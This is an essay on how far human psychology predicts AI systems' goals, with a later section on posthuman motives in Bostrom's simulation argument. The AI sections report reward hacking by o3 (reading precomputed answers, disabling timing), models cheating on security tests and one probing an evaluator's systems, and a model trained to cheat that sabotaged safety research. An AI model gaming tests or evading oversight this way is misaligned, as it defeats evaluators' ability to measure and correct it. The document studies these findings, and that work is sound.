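He was partly right. Today's best chess programs include a neural network that evaluates a position without searching ahead, and they play worse without it. But he wrongly thought there was only one way to find good moves. People make the same kind of assumption when they conclude that a mind must be like ours because it works, or that it can't work because it isn't like ours.

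Someone who saw only Deep Blue's moves could reasonably have predicted that it would try to win its next game, but not that losing would upset it.

### Animals and ghosts

People who study AI risk may themselves anthropomorphise by assuming that any sufficiently capable system will be something like an animal. Even the rational agent of the formal models began as an idealised human. An animal has one body and one point of view, does one thing at a time, and descends from ancestors that all lived long enough to reproduce. An AI system need not have any of these features. A company could do a lot of clever work with thousands of small programs that each handle one part of a job and then stop, and nothing in the arrangement would correspond to a creature that wants to go on living.

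This is a fair complaint about what people treat as inevitable. It is less convincing as a description of current products, because companies want, and are building, single systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves.

In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models, the networks behind today's assistants. The table summarizes his comparison.

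| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main influence | Natural selection | Imitation of human text |
| What later shaping favours | Survival, status, offspring | High scores on tasks, approval from users |
| Cost of failing at one task | Possibly death | Usually little |
| Dispositions to expect | Fear, anger, a drive for power, curiosity | Guessing how a task is scored, flattery, uneven abilities |

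He says commercial evolution shapes these models more than biological evolution does. In an interview that Willison quotes, he says developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate people instead of running anything like evolution.

Karpathy offers no experiments, but his way of thinking does lead to predictions. For example, we should expect a model to flatter its users, because companies keep the versions that users like. We have less reason to expect a fear of death, since no model has ancestors that survived by fearing it. But models learn from text written by people who did fear death, and a good imitator may reproduce that fear. So a motive that evolution gave us can still reach a model through our writing, and we can't tell from Karpathy's list of pressures how much of it will.

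### Understanding a mind from the inside

Whether an AI thinks as we do also affects how well we can predict and direct it. If a friend looks at the sky and goes back indoors for an umbrella, we know she expects rain, because rain and umbrellas play the same part in our lives as in hers. We infer her thoughts from our own, which we couldn't do with a mind that didn't share our ways of thinking.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to build an AI about as capable as a person. If it thinks much as we do, we can understand it fairly well, but it could soon surpass us because its owners could copy it, speed it up and give it more memory. If it doesn't think as we do, we can only extrapolate from what it does, and extrapolation tends to fail when a system meets something new or becomes more capable, which is when we most need to predict it.

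Real systems will fall somewhere between the two. Some constraints apply to any capable agent, however it thinks. A proof has to be valid, a bargain has to be worth something to both sides, and the convergent reasons to survive and acquire resources don't depend on thinking like a human. To predict anything else about a system, we need either some likeness between it and us or an explicit understanding of how it works.

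*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, an online essay, draws on a mathematical result that observers can't separate an agent's goals from how rationally it pursues them by watching its behaviour alone. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. People can tell these apart in each other because they share a faculty for reading motives and roughly agree on the motives they infer. The same faculty also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market.

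A commenter replied that aliens could learn what "wants to take a walk" means from enough labelled examples, as a new factory worker learns what her colleague means by a machine "playing up". The aliens would go wrong only in unusual cases. Language models are some evidence for this, since they have learned from text to discuss human motives very well. But a superintelligence or a simulator is an unusual case, and nobody has labelled examples of what either wants.

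### Speech

An AI system can resemble us in what it says, the concepts it uses and the goals it pursues, but a resemblance in one doesn't guarantee a resemblance in the others. An actor playing Macbeth says that he wants the crown, and he has to understand ambition to play the part. But his own goal is to perform well, and perhaps to get a better part next season.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, similarly compares an AI assistant to a character in a story. In the paper's example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To predict how the story continues, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Pre-training therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them,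 the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to Hamlet, even if it is risky to attribute them to the network that produces it.

This would explain some odd behavior. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers had no reason to train for any of this. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, says that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

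What a model says is poor evidence about its goals, even when it sounds inhuman. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would reward that goal. But paperclips are the stock example in human writing about dangerous AI, so the model was most likely completing a familiar human story rather than revealing an alien mind.

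### Concepts

The evidence for human-like concepts is better, because researchers can look inside the network. They find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, then strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers strengthened patterns that are active when a model reads about secretive or sarcastic people, and the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic too. The model seems to use the same concepts to produce the Assistant's character as it uses to follow characters in a book.

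Other work fits this. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default.

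A commenter on *The persona selection model* suggests that a pre-trained network sorts things into sandwiches and non-sandwiches much as we do. It differs from us on words like "virtuous", where people probably differ from each other too.

There are two reasons to be cautious about using the human model. Marks and colleagues point out that human-like patterns may be the easiest for researchers to recognise, so alien ones could be going unnoticed. Models also make mistakes that few people would. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests.

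Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to poor execution. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know that this is wrong. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a failed attempt at human behaviour.

Having a concept doesn't mean having the motive that goes with it. A crime novelist can understand murder well enough to write about it convincingly without wanting to kill anyone.

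### What the systems work towards

The clearest evidence that an AI system's goals can differ from what its speech and concepts suggest comes from cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 programming tasks. One task was to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Instead, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out. It also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. Getting a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking.

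Older systems had done similar things without any representation of what their designers intended. One that played a boat-racing game had no concept of a race. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 out of 20 runs when METR presented that task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences.

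METR's human test-takers also earned more for a higher score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. The humans had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Like a person, o3 disavowed cheating and often recognised it, but it cheated far more readily than these people did.

That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that a capable AI will know what we want and not care, and it counts against the idea of a machine that goes wrong because it doesn't understand. But cheating on a programming test is very different from causing the disasters they predict. The results also varied widely by task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks and in every run of a particular task from another set. On some tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

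Training rewards whatever gets a high score, and cheating gets one, so METR can explain the cheating without a human motive such as greed or laziness. METR suspects its tests resemble the exercises in which o3 earned points for results more than the conversations in which it learned to respect users' wishes. Karpathy's comparison would lead us to expect the same.

Newer models still cheat on tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests. In one case, staff had made a mistake in setting up a test that left it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own systems.

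When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so it is too simple to say that the models generally knew they were breaking them and didn't care.

In these tests, more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. The institute concludes that the details of training matter a great deal, and a comparison by the security company Gray Swan gives an idea of how much. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, across 25 scenarios OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

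The rates depend on the test. Opus 5.5, one of those two Claude models, had a rate of 11% on a different benchmark that IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes. Still, the highest rate in Gray Swan's comparison is nearly 80 times the lowest, even though all of these models learned from human writing and their makers all wanted helpful assistants. Someone who knew only that a model had learned from human text could not have predicted whether its rate would be high or low. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently from usual, which makes its motives harder to infer from any such test.

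### When a human explanation works

The human model does better at explaining how training one behaviour affects other behaviour. Anthropic found that after it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The connection is easier to see if we ask what sort of person would cheat. One answer is a malicious person, who might do the other things too. On this account, the training changed the Assistant's character.

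The same account helps explain why the wider misbehaviour went away when the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training. A person who cheats on request is only following instructions. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

These effects surprised researchers, although the idea that language models simulate characters was already several years old. So the theory has been better at explaining results than at predicting them. Still, picturing the model as a blind machine or an unknowable alien would not have suggested the remedy.

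The two sides disagree most directly about resentment. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it anthropomorphic to claim that AIs will turn on us because we made them work without pay, since a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuits that make people vengeful. Marks and colleagues think a network might well produce a resentful Assistant, because human writing would lead it to predict resentment from a character made to work without consent. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant well, whether or not it has feelings.

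Training on stories about mistreated workers gives us some reason to expect resentment from an AI system, although intelligence by itself does not. How strong that reason is depends on whether the Assistant's character controls what the system does.

### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how far the human model applies. At one extreme, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons we can't guess, and could stop. They also describe a possibility in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking for as long as possible. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user's interest fades. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention, although none of its characters wanted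 it.

One experiment suggests that a model's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless puzzle about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training typically put the chances near even. These preferences are the ones we would expect the Assistant to have, so the result doesn't show that an alien creature is in charge.

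Goals can arise without any human model. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against themselves, with no human games to copy. The more developers rely on this kind of training by trial and reward, the less we can assume that an assistant's goals come from characters in its training text. Marks and colleagues accept this, but their impression is that the theory predicted behaviour no worse in 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training. They describe this impression as an intuition and not a measurement.

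### Conditions for inferring from humans

We can reasonably expect a human trait in an AI system when something in the system's history would have produced it. Human writing is full of people who explain themselves politely and get frustrated by difficult work, so we should not be surprised when an assistant does the same. If people have a trait only because of their bodies or their evolution, we should be able to name another cause for it before we expect it in an AI system.

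The evidence also has to be about the same behavior as the prediction. Fluent talk about fairness is evidence that a system will keep talking that way. To predict that it will act fairly when it could gain by cheating, we need to have seen what it does in that situation, preferably in several different tests and with no sign that it was being tested.

We then have to check whether later training rewarded something else. People who write about cheating mostly disapprove of it, and o3 had learned this disapproval, but it had also learned to get high scores. Inferring from humans is safest when nobody has rewarded the system for departing from the human pattern, and when people have often been in the situation and written about it. An assistant consoling a bereaved user meets both conditions fairly well, but one coordinating thousands of copies of itself fails the second, because no human has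 ever done that.

These conditions apply to each system separately. The low rate of cheating in GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, some evidence about the next model that OpenAI trains in the same way, and very little about Grok. We can learn almost nothing from the human model about a program that has learned only by playing Go against itself, and we would do better to read the rule by which it scores a game.

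## Would future civilizations want to simulate their ancestors?

One of the three possibilities in Bostrom's simulation argument is that almost no posthuman civilizations run many ancestor-simulations. That depends largely on what posthumans want. We can't test posthumans as METR tested o3, but we can use the argument's formula to calculate how common the wish to simulate one's ancestors would have to be.

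### The formula

Imagine a large number of civilizations that reach our level of technology. On average, each contains H people before it becomes posthuman or dies out. A fraction f_P of them become posthuman, and a posthuman civilization runs N ancestor-simulations on average. Each simulation covers the whole history up to that stage, so it contains about H simulated people. For every civilization we started with, there are therefore H unsimulated people and f_P × N × H simulated ones. The simulated share of all these people is

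f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

H appears in every term, so it cancels out. Bostrom then splits N into two factors. The interest fraction, f_I, is the share of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations, or contain some members who want to and can afford a significant number. N_I is the average number that these interested civilizations run. So N = f_I × N_I, and

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

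If the civilizations interested in simulating their ancestors run an enormous number of simulations on average (N_I), at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilizations survive to a posthuman stage (f_P is close to zero), almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations (f_I is close to zero), or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated (f_sim is close to one). Estimating f_P requires predicting whether civilizations survive, while N_I depends mainly on computing power. Estimating f_I requires predicting motives, because it depends on what posthumans want and whether anybody stops them.

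Bostrom argues that N_I would be enormous because simulating people would take only a tiny share of a future civilization's computing power. He estimates that a computer could simulate a human brain with between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people living 50 years each, and concludes that simulating all human mental history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate that history in a millionth of a second. (His inputs multiply out to about 15 times his totals, but he allows for much larger errors.) Simulating the rest of the world adds little, because it needs only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. The simulation could leave out the inside of the Earth, for example, and fill in what a microscope shows when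 somebody looks through it.

All this assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts this in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), because he thinks experience probably depends on physical details of living brains, such as large-scale electrical oscillations, that a computer would represent without having. If he is right, simulators would need something much more like real brains, which would take too many resources to make in huge numbers, and N_I would stay small whatever posthumans wanted.

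### How rare the wish can be

Suppose that a tenth of civilizations become posthuman, and that each interested civilization uses one planet-sized computer for one second. That is enough computation for a million ancestor-simulations, at the higher of Bostrom's two estimates of how much each one requires. So f_P = 0.1, N_I = 10^6, and f_P × N_I = 100,000. The table shows what happens as the interest fraction falls.

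| Interested posthuman civilizations (f_I) | f_P × f_I × N_I | Simulated share of people (f_sim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even if 99,999 out of every 100,000 posthuman civilizations had no interest in their ancestors, half of all people with experiences like ours would be simulated. If the interested ones used the computer for an hour instead of a second, one interested civilization in 360 million would be enough to produce the same fraction. So we can't estimate f_sim by asking what a typical posthuman would want, because f_sim could be high even if nearly all posthumans had better things to do.

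The philosopher Barry Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, makes a similar point about individuals. He answers the question "Would anyone bother?" by arguing that if several billion people owned computers that could simulate a human life, even occasional use would soon produce a great many simulated lives. Six billion people lived through about 2.2 trillion days in 2002. If future people experience as many simulated days set in that year, a person who seems to be living in 2002 has an even chance of being in a simulation. Ten billion future people would each have to spend about 220 days in a simulated 2002 to reach that total. That would require a lot of interest in a single year, so the case for huge numbers of simulated lives is much stronger if the simulated people are software.

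But N_I also depends on motives. Bostrom's computing estimates indicate how many simulations an interested civilization could run, which may be far more than it would want. A historian who wonders how her ancestors lived might be satisfied with one simulation, or with ten if she had several theories to compare. If f_P were 0.1 and interested civilizations ran ten simulations each, f_sim could not exceed 0.5, even if every posthuman civilization were interested. The argument works only if somebody wants an enormous number of simulations, or if an enormous number of people each want a few.

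### From our wishes to theirs

Bostrom writes that many humans would like to run ancestor-simulations if they had the resources. Bostrom (2005) suggests some reasons in *Why Make a Matrix?*, a chapter for a book about the *Matrix* films. Historians might want to learn about their past, or find out what would have happened if Napoleon had lost. Artists might make simulated worlds as we make operas, and tourists might want holidays in another century. He expects many simulations "if future people are anything like present people", provided they have the technology and the legal right.

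That is a large condition, and he doesn't claim that it holds. Later in the chapter, he says we can't infer from what people want today that beings advanced enough to build such worlds would want the same things. He uses present wishes to make a more modest point, that if many people now want to run ancestor-simulations, f_I can be close to zero only if something removes the wish or prevents people from acting on it. We can then ask how likely that is.

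This is a sensible way to reason about descendants who inherit our motives and gradually alter them. It is less suitable for a civilization run by an AI whose goals were never human, since such an AI would not start with a human wish to simulate ancestors that it could later lose.

The journalist John Tierney relied on the condition more heavily. In *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (2007), he put the chance that we are simulated above 20%, and maybe above 50%. He thought our descendants would probably survive to build the necessary computers, and that if the computers' owners were anything like players of SimCity and World of Warcraft, they would run simulations for the chance to control history. Someone who had never enjoyed such games might have given a lower number on the same evidence.

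Bostrom's argument requires only that some future beings want to simulate their ancestors, not that most do. A medieval king might have predicted that people with a thousand times his wealth would keep many falcons. He would have been wrong about most rich people today, but right that some people still keep falcons. A prediction about ancestor simulations could be right in the same way, but it concerns beings who may differ from us much more than we differ from people in the Middle Ages.

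### Bans and lost interest

Bostrom describes two ways f_I could be close to zero. In the first, posthumans all come to think that ancestor-simulations are wrong because the people in them suffer. He isn't sure they would, since most of us think it is good that the human race exists. Even if they did, their society would have to be able to stop anyone from running the simulations anyway, because, as he told Tierney, "the fact that something is immoral doesn't mean it won't happen".

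The ban would have to work extremely well. Suppose every posthuman civilization bans ancestor-simulations, but in one civilization in 1,000 somebody gets around it for one second of computer time. Then f_I is 1 in 1,000, and 99% of people are still simulated. For simulated people to be a minority, the ban has to fail in fewer than one civilization in 100,000. No human law comes close to this, but a posthuman government might be able to watch every computer, which no human government can do.

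Alternatively, almost all posthumans might lose the desire to simulate their ancestors. Bostrom suggests that they might know too much to learn anything from such simulations, and might have more efficient ways to enjoy themselves. In a March 2001 email reply to Hanson, he described this as practically all posthuman civilizations losing "a typical human motivation". He hoped this was true, because he thought simulators would often end a simulation when its people were about to become posthuman and need a lot of computing power to simulate.

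He says that either case requires strong convergence among advanced civilizations. This is clearly true of a ban, which requires everyone to adopt the same rule. It is less clear for lost interest. A hundred people can all have hobbies other than breeding newts without agreeing on anything. Posthumans could likewise pursue very different goals that all leave out their ancestors. Convergence is demanding only if they start with our curiosity about the past and every one of them has to lose it. Still, we would expect to find a newt breeder among a hundred thousand people, and each civilization may have billions of members, so some of them might still want to simulate their ancestors.

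The two causes can also combine. If 99% of posthuman civilizations lost the desire, and bans worked in 99% of the rest, f_I would be 1 in 10,000. With the same f_P and N_I as before, f_sim would still be about 0.91.

Posthumans may have other reasons to abstain. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris builds on work by Preston Greene and thinks self-preservation would deter simulators who might be simulated themselves. Posthumans might also simulate their past but avoid making anyone in the simulations conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, includes this among his "sim blockers", things that would prevent simulated beings like us from greatly outnumbering unsimulated ones. A historian studying why an empire fell may need to know what its people did, without needing anybody to feel it. But nobody knows whether human behavior can be simulated in full detail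 without producing experience.

### Pearce's doubt

In *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of his proposal to abolish suffering, the philosopher David Pearce doubts that a superintelligence able to run ancestor-simulations would choose to. He thinks the idea seems plausible only because the phrase "running an ancestor-simulation" makes it sound like research. But a faithful simulation of our past would include Auschwitz, slavery and AIDS, with conscious victims, and nobody would give a grant to a scientist who proposed to bring those back.

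Pearce considers the reply that simulators might value life as most people do, and think the good in our world worth the bad. He answers that every simulation uses computing power that could have run a better one, so simulators who valued happy lives would create paradises instead of worlds like ours. He also expects more intelligent beings to understand better what it is like to be somebody else. He finds it inconceivable that beings who knew what it was like to be burned alive as a witch would make it happen again.

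This last argument assumes that understanding suffering makes a mind want to prevent it, but a skilled torturer may understand pain very well. Pearce includes empathy in his idea of intelligence, so he expects posthumans to become kinder as they become cleverer, much as Myers and Everett's participants did with OmegaAI. He complains that other people treat posthumans like the Greek gods, as larger versions of ourselves, but his own posthumans are rather like a larger version of a compassionate person. If they are our descendants, we can reasonably hope they will be compassionate, but almost every civilization would need enough compassion to stop all its members from simulating their ancestors.

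The argument that simulators would have better uses for their computing power depends on how single-minded they are. A simulator that wanted only to create as much happiness as possible would not simulate a world like ours. But one with several goals might, just as someone who cares about famine relief may still spend an evening on her family tree when she could have been raising money.

Some people respond to Pearce that posthuman motives may be beyond our understanding, so we can't rule anything out. He replies that in that case we have no reason to expect ancestor-simulations either. The idea comes from early twenty-first-century humans, and it appeals to us because it seems like something a more advanced version of ourselves would enjoy. This is a good answer to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to expect simulations. But Pearce then suggests that the probability might be vanishingly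 small, because posthumans will have such an immense range of things to do. Having many options doesn't make each of them unlikely to be chosen. People in London could do an immense range of things this afternoon, and many of them will make tea. Without some idea of what posthumans want, the number of their options is no more a reason for a low f_I than for a high one.

### Simulators who are not our descendants

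Critics also object that the argument makes the simulators too much like us by assuming that they are descended from us or from people like us. The simulators might instead have made us because they are interested in inventing strange creatures. Or they might be running a universe to compute something, with people as an accidental result. There are far more possible simulators of these kinds than possible descendants of ours.

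But we should weight each kind of possible simulator by how many simulations containing people like us it would run. Many films are set in the past because people are interested in it, even though the past is a tiny part of what films could be about. Similarly, simulators interested in their own history could account for a large share of simulated humans, even if they were a small share of possible simulators. However, we can't estimate these weights without predicting simulators' motives, which is what the critics say we can't do.

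A stronger reply is that the argument loses its evidence without descendants like us. We have some reason to think that a civilization like ours might build enormous computers and be interested in its past, because we already build computers and are interested in ours. We know nothing comparable about alien simulators outside our universe. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says he focused on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there. He doesn't see how we could estimate how similar our simulators are to us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives.

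In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book, Chalmers correctly points out that counting humanlike people in simulations other than ancestor-simulations can only increase f_sim, because it adds people to the simulated side. But this doesn't establish how many to add, and it can't make up for a lack of evidence that anyone runs ancestor-simulations.

The simulation argument depends on posthumans being somewhat like us, and gets weaker the less alike we suppose they are. It is supposed to show that, on our own picture of the world, most minds like ours are simulated. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks it loses much of its force if its defenders can't explain why anyone would run the simulations and fall back on "who knows why they'd do it?" He asks, for example, why a research project would simulate a whole world rather than a small part of it for a short time.

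In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that posthumans would have the same kinds of reasons to run simulations as people do now, such as science, engineering and prediction. He accepts that ethics, expense or lack of interest could outweigh these reasons. But he thinks even a sceptic should give a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10% chance that simulators would create many of them. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which he considers enough to take the idea seriously.

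Chalmers's reasons make it likely that posthumans would simulate something, but not that they would simulate conscious people in large numbers. An engineer can simulate a wing without simulating the passengers. His 10% for simulators' choices is therefore a guess, though not an unreasonable one, about a more specific wish.

### A civilization with one goal system

Bostrom says that if f_I is close to zero, posthuman societies won't contain "relatively wealthy independent agents" who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them. This could happen if a single goal system, perhaps that of a superintelligence, controlled everything a civilization did, so that it had no eccentric members with their own computers.

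Suppose first that a civilization has ten billion members. Each can use one planet-sized computer for one second, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to spend that second on ancestor-simulations. On average, ten of them will do so and run ten million simulations in total. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose that a single goal system controls all ten billion seconds and has the same one-in-a-billion chance of wanting ancestor-simulations. Almost every such civilization will run none. But one that wants them could spend all ten billion seconds on them, enough for 10^16 simulations. The average over a very large number of civilizations would again be ten million each. The formula uses only the average, so f_sim would be the same.

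That average is a good guide only if there are billions of civilizations. If there are 1,000, the chance that at least one has a goal system that includes running ancestor-simulations is about one in a million, so there will almost certainly be no ancestor-simulations. Control by one goal system therefore doesn't make simulations rarer on average, but it can make it very likely that none exist.

The chance may also differ between the two cases. People choosing one goal system for everybody might settle on aims that most accepted and leave out the hobbies of a few. They might also fail to give the system the goals they intended, in which case we could infer little about its goals from human hobbies. If the system objected to ancestor-simulations, it could enforce a ban far better than any government of independent people.

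Chalmers considers an even simpler case in his online appendices. We may be the only humanlike civilization in the galaxy and happen never to create simulated people. He finds this more plausible than a strong convergence, because it requires only one civilization not to create them.

These cases show that a small chance that posthumans will want ancestor-simulations is different from a small share of posthumans wanting them. Suppose we think there is a 99.9% chance that all posthumans lose the desire and a 0.1% chance that they all keep it. The probability that we are simulated is then only about 0.1%, because there is a 99.9% chance that nobody runs any simulations. If we instead put the average value of f_I, 1 in 1,000, into the formula with the earlier numbers, we would get an f_sim of 0.99. A rare minority of interested posthumans would be enough, but to expect one, we need a reason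 to think that posthumans differ from one another and are free to act on their differences.

### The 2011 repair

The formula also had a mistake that went unnoticed for years. It cancels out H, which is valid only if the civilizations that run ancestor-simulations had about as many people beforehand as the civilizations that don't. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) shows that the result can be badly wrong otherwise.

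For example, suppose there are only two civilizations. One has a trillion people and dies out. The other has a billion people, becomes posthuman and runs 100 ancestor-simulations. Half of the civilizations become posthuman, and posthuman civilizations run 100 simulations on average, so the formula gives an f_sim of 50/51, or 98%. But only 100 billion people are simulated and just over a trillion are not, so the true share of simulated people is about 9%.

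Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, one of which is to assume that the two kinds of civilization don't differ too much in population. They show that the argument still works if the difference is no more than a factor of a million. If civilizations that run simulations typically had 100 billion people first, the others would need an average of more than 10^17 people each to break this assumption. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many.

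The other suggested repair is to compare only people at the same point in history. The method is to rank everyone in each history by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor, then look at the person ranked one billionth. Every history that gets that far contains exactly one such person, however long it lasts, so the share of these people who are simulated equals the share of such histories that are simulated.

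*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports mistakes in both repaired versions and argues that the corrected arguments are much less impressive. None of this work estimates f_I.

### Twenty or twenty-five per cent

In his 2005 chapter, Bostrom wrote that it would be quite reasonable to assign a probability of "something like 20%" to the idea that we live in a simulation. He gave Tierney the same number two years later and called it a gut feeling. Godfrey-Smith and Harris both report that Chalmers's estimate is about 25%.

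These numbers depend heavily on what we think posthumans will want. Suppose f_P is still 0.1, N_I is still a million, and we know that f_I is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Someone who gives the higher value a 20% chance should put the probability of being simulated at 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. If she changed her mind about the simulators' motives and gave the higher value a 60% chance, her answer would rise to about 60%.

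In the original paper, Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, because we know so little about them. His argument doesn't require this. Its principle of indifference applies only among the people one might be, and he says that the principle doesn't in general apply to competing hypotheses. The result of an even division also depends on how we list the possibilities. Dividing evenly among Bostrom's three would give the simulation hypothesis 33%, while dividing evenly among that hypothesis and the six sim blockers in Chalmers's summary of his book would give it 14%.

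In a reply to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who published it as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom wrote that the simulation hypothesis may have little practical importance at first. He thought its importance could grow as people analyse it further, including by considering what motives advanced civilizations might have for creating simulations. He advised diffidence about those motives, but not necessarily complete despair. He now tends not to give a probability for the simulation hypothesis, partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has. He has noticed that people who hear the argument often find one of its three possibilities obviously true, but they don't all choose the same one.

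## Reasons for and against running simulations that need no human tastes

Most reasons people give for expecting ancestor-simulations appeal to human motives, such as curiosity about the past. But an agent without curiosity, such as one that only wants to make paperclips, might still simulate people like us if doing so helped it achieve its goal.

It would need a question that a simulation could answer. Even then, large numbers of people like us would exist as a result only if the following were also true:

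- A cheaper, coarser model with no conscious people in it would not be good enough.
- The question is about creatures like us and not, say, about stars.
- The agent needs a great many runs, not just one or two.

### Forecasts and research

An agent choosing between plans might simulate the outcome of each, but such forecasts would rarely contain anyone like us, because they would be about the simulator's own future, in a world that already has enormous computers. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that nobody around us has invented this technology yet, so if we are in a simulation, it is about the past.

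Greene thinks researchers might simulate the past to find out what would have happened under different conditions. Somebody who wanted to know what caused the First World War could vary the starting conditions over a very large number of runs and look for patterns, whereas somebody who only wanted to experience the war would need just one run. A coarse model might not be enough, Greene argues, because simulated people would behave like real ones only if the computation behind them closely matched the human mind. He accepts the common view that this would make them conscious. The weak point is the assumption that the simulator would want to answer such a question, since an AI that only wants to make paperclips has no use for the causes of the First World War unless knowing them changes what it does next.

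Other civilizations might simulate us to answer scientific questions. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, suggests that we could be in a simulation run to study the origin of life on various planets. But that study could stop billions of years before anyone builds a city, and Tomasik notes that simulators can run many short simulations with the computing power needed for one long one.

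A species at our stage is more relevant to Fermi's paradox, the question of why we see no other civilizations. *Turchin et al Publish New Paper on the Simulation's Termination Risk* (2019), a notice from the technology think tank IEET, uses the term "Fermi simulation" for a simulation in which aliens try to answer this question by simulating the disasters that could destroy a civilization.

A commenter on the online post *Our Reality* suggested that a civilization might simulate others to see how they approach philosophy. If its own methods had a blind spot, it might learn from thinkers who had never been taught those methods, so it would have to leave the simulated civilizations alone. Another commenter objected that filling huge numbers of worlds with bad philosophy is a strange way to get good philosophy.

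Most research simulations don't need conscious people. The philosopher Bradford Saad gives the example of a simulated nuclear winter, which could help people recover from a real one even if nobody in the simulation felt anything.

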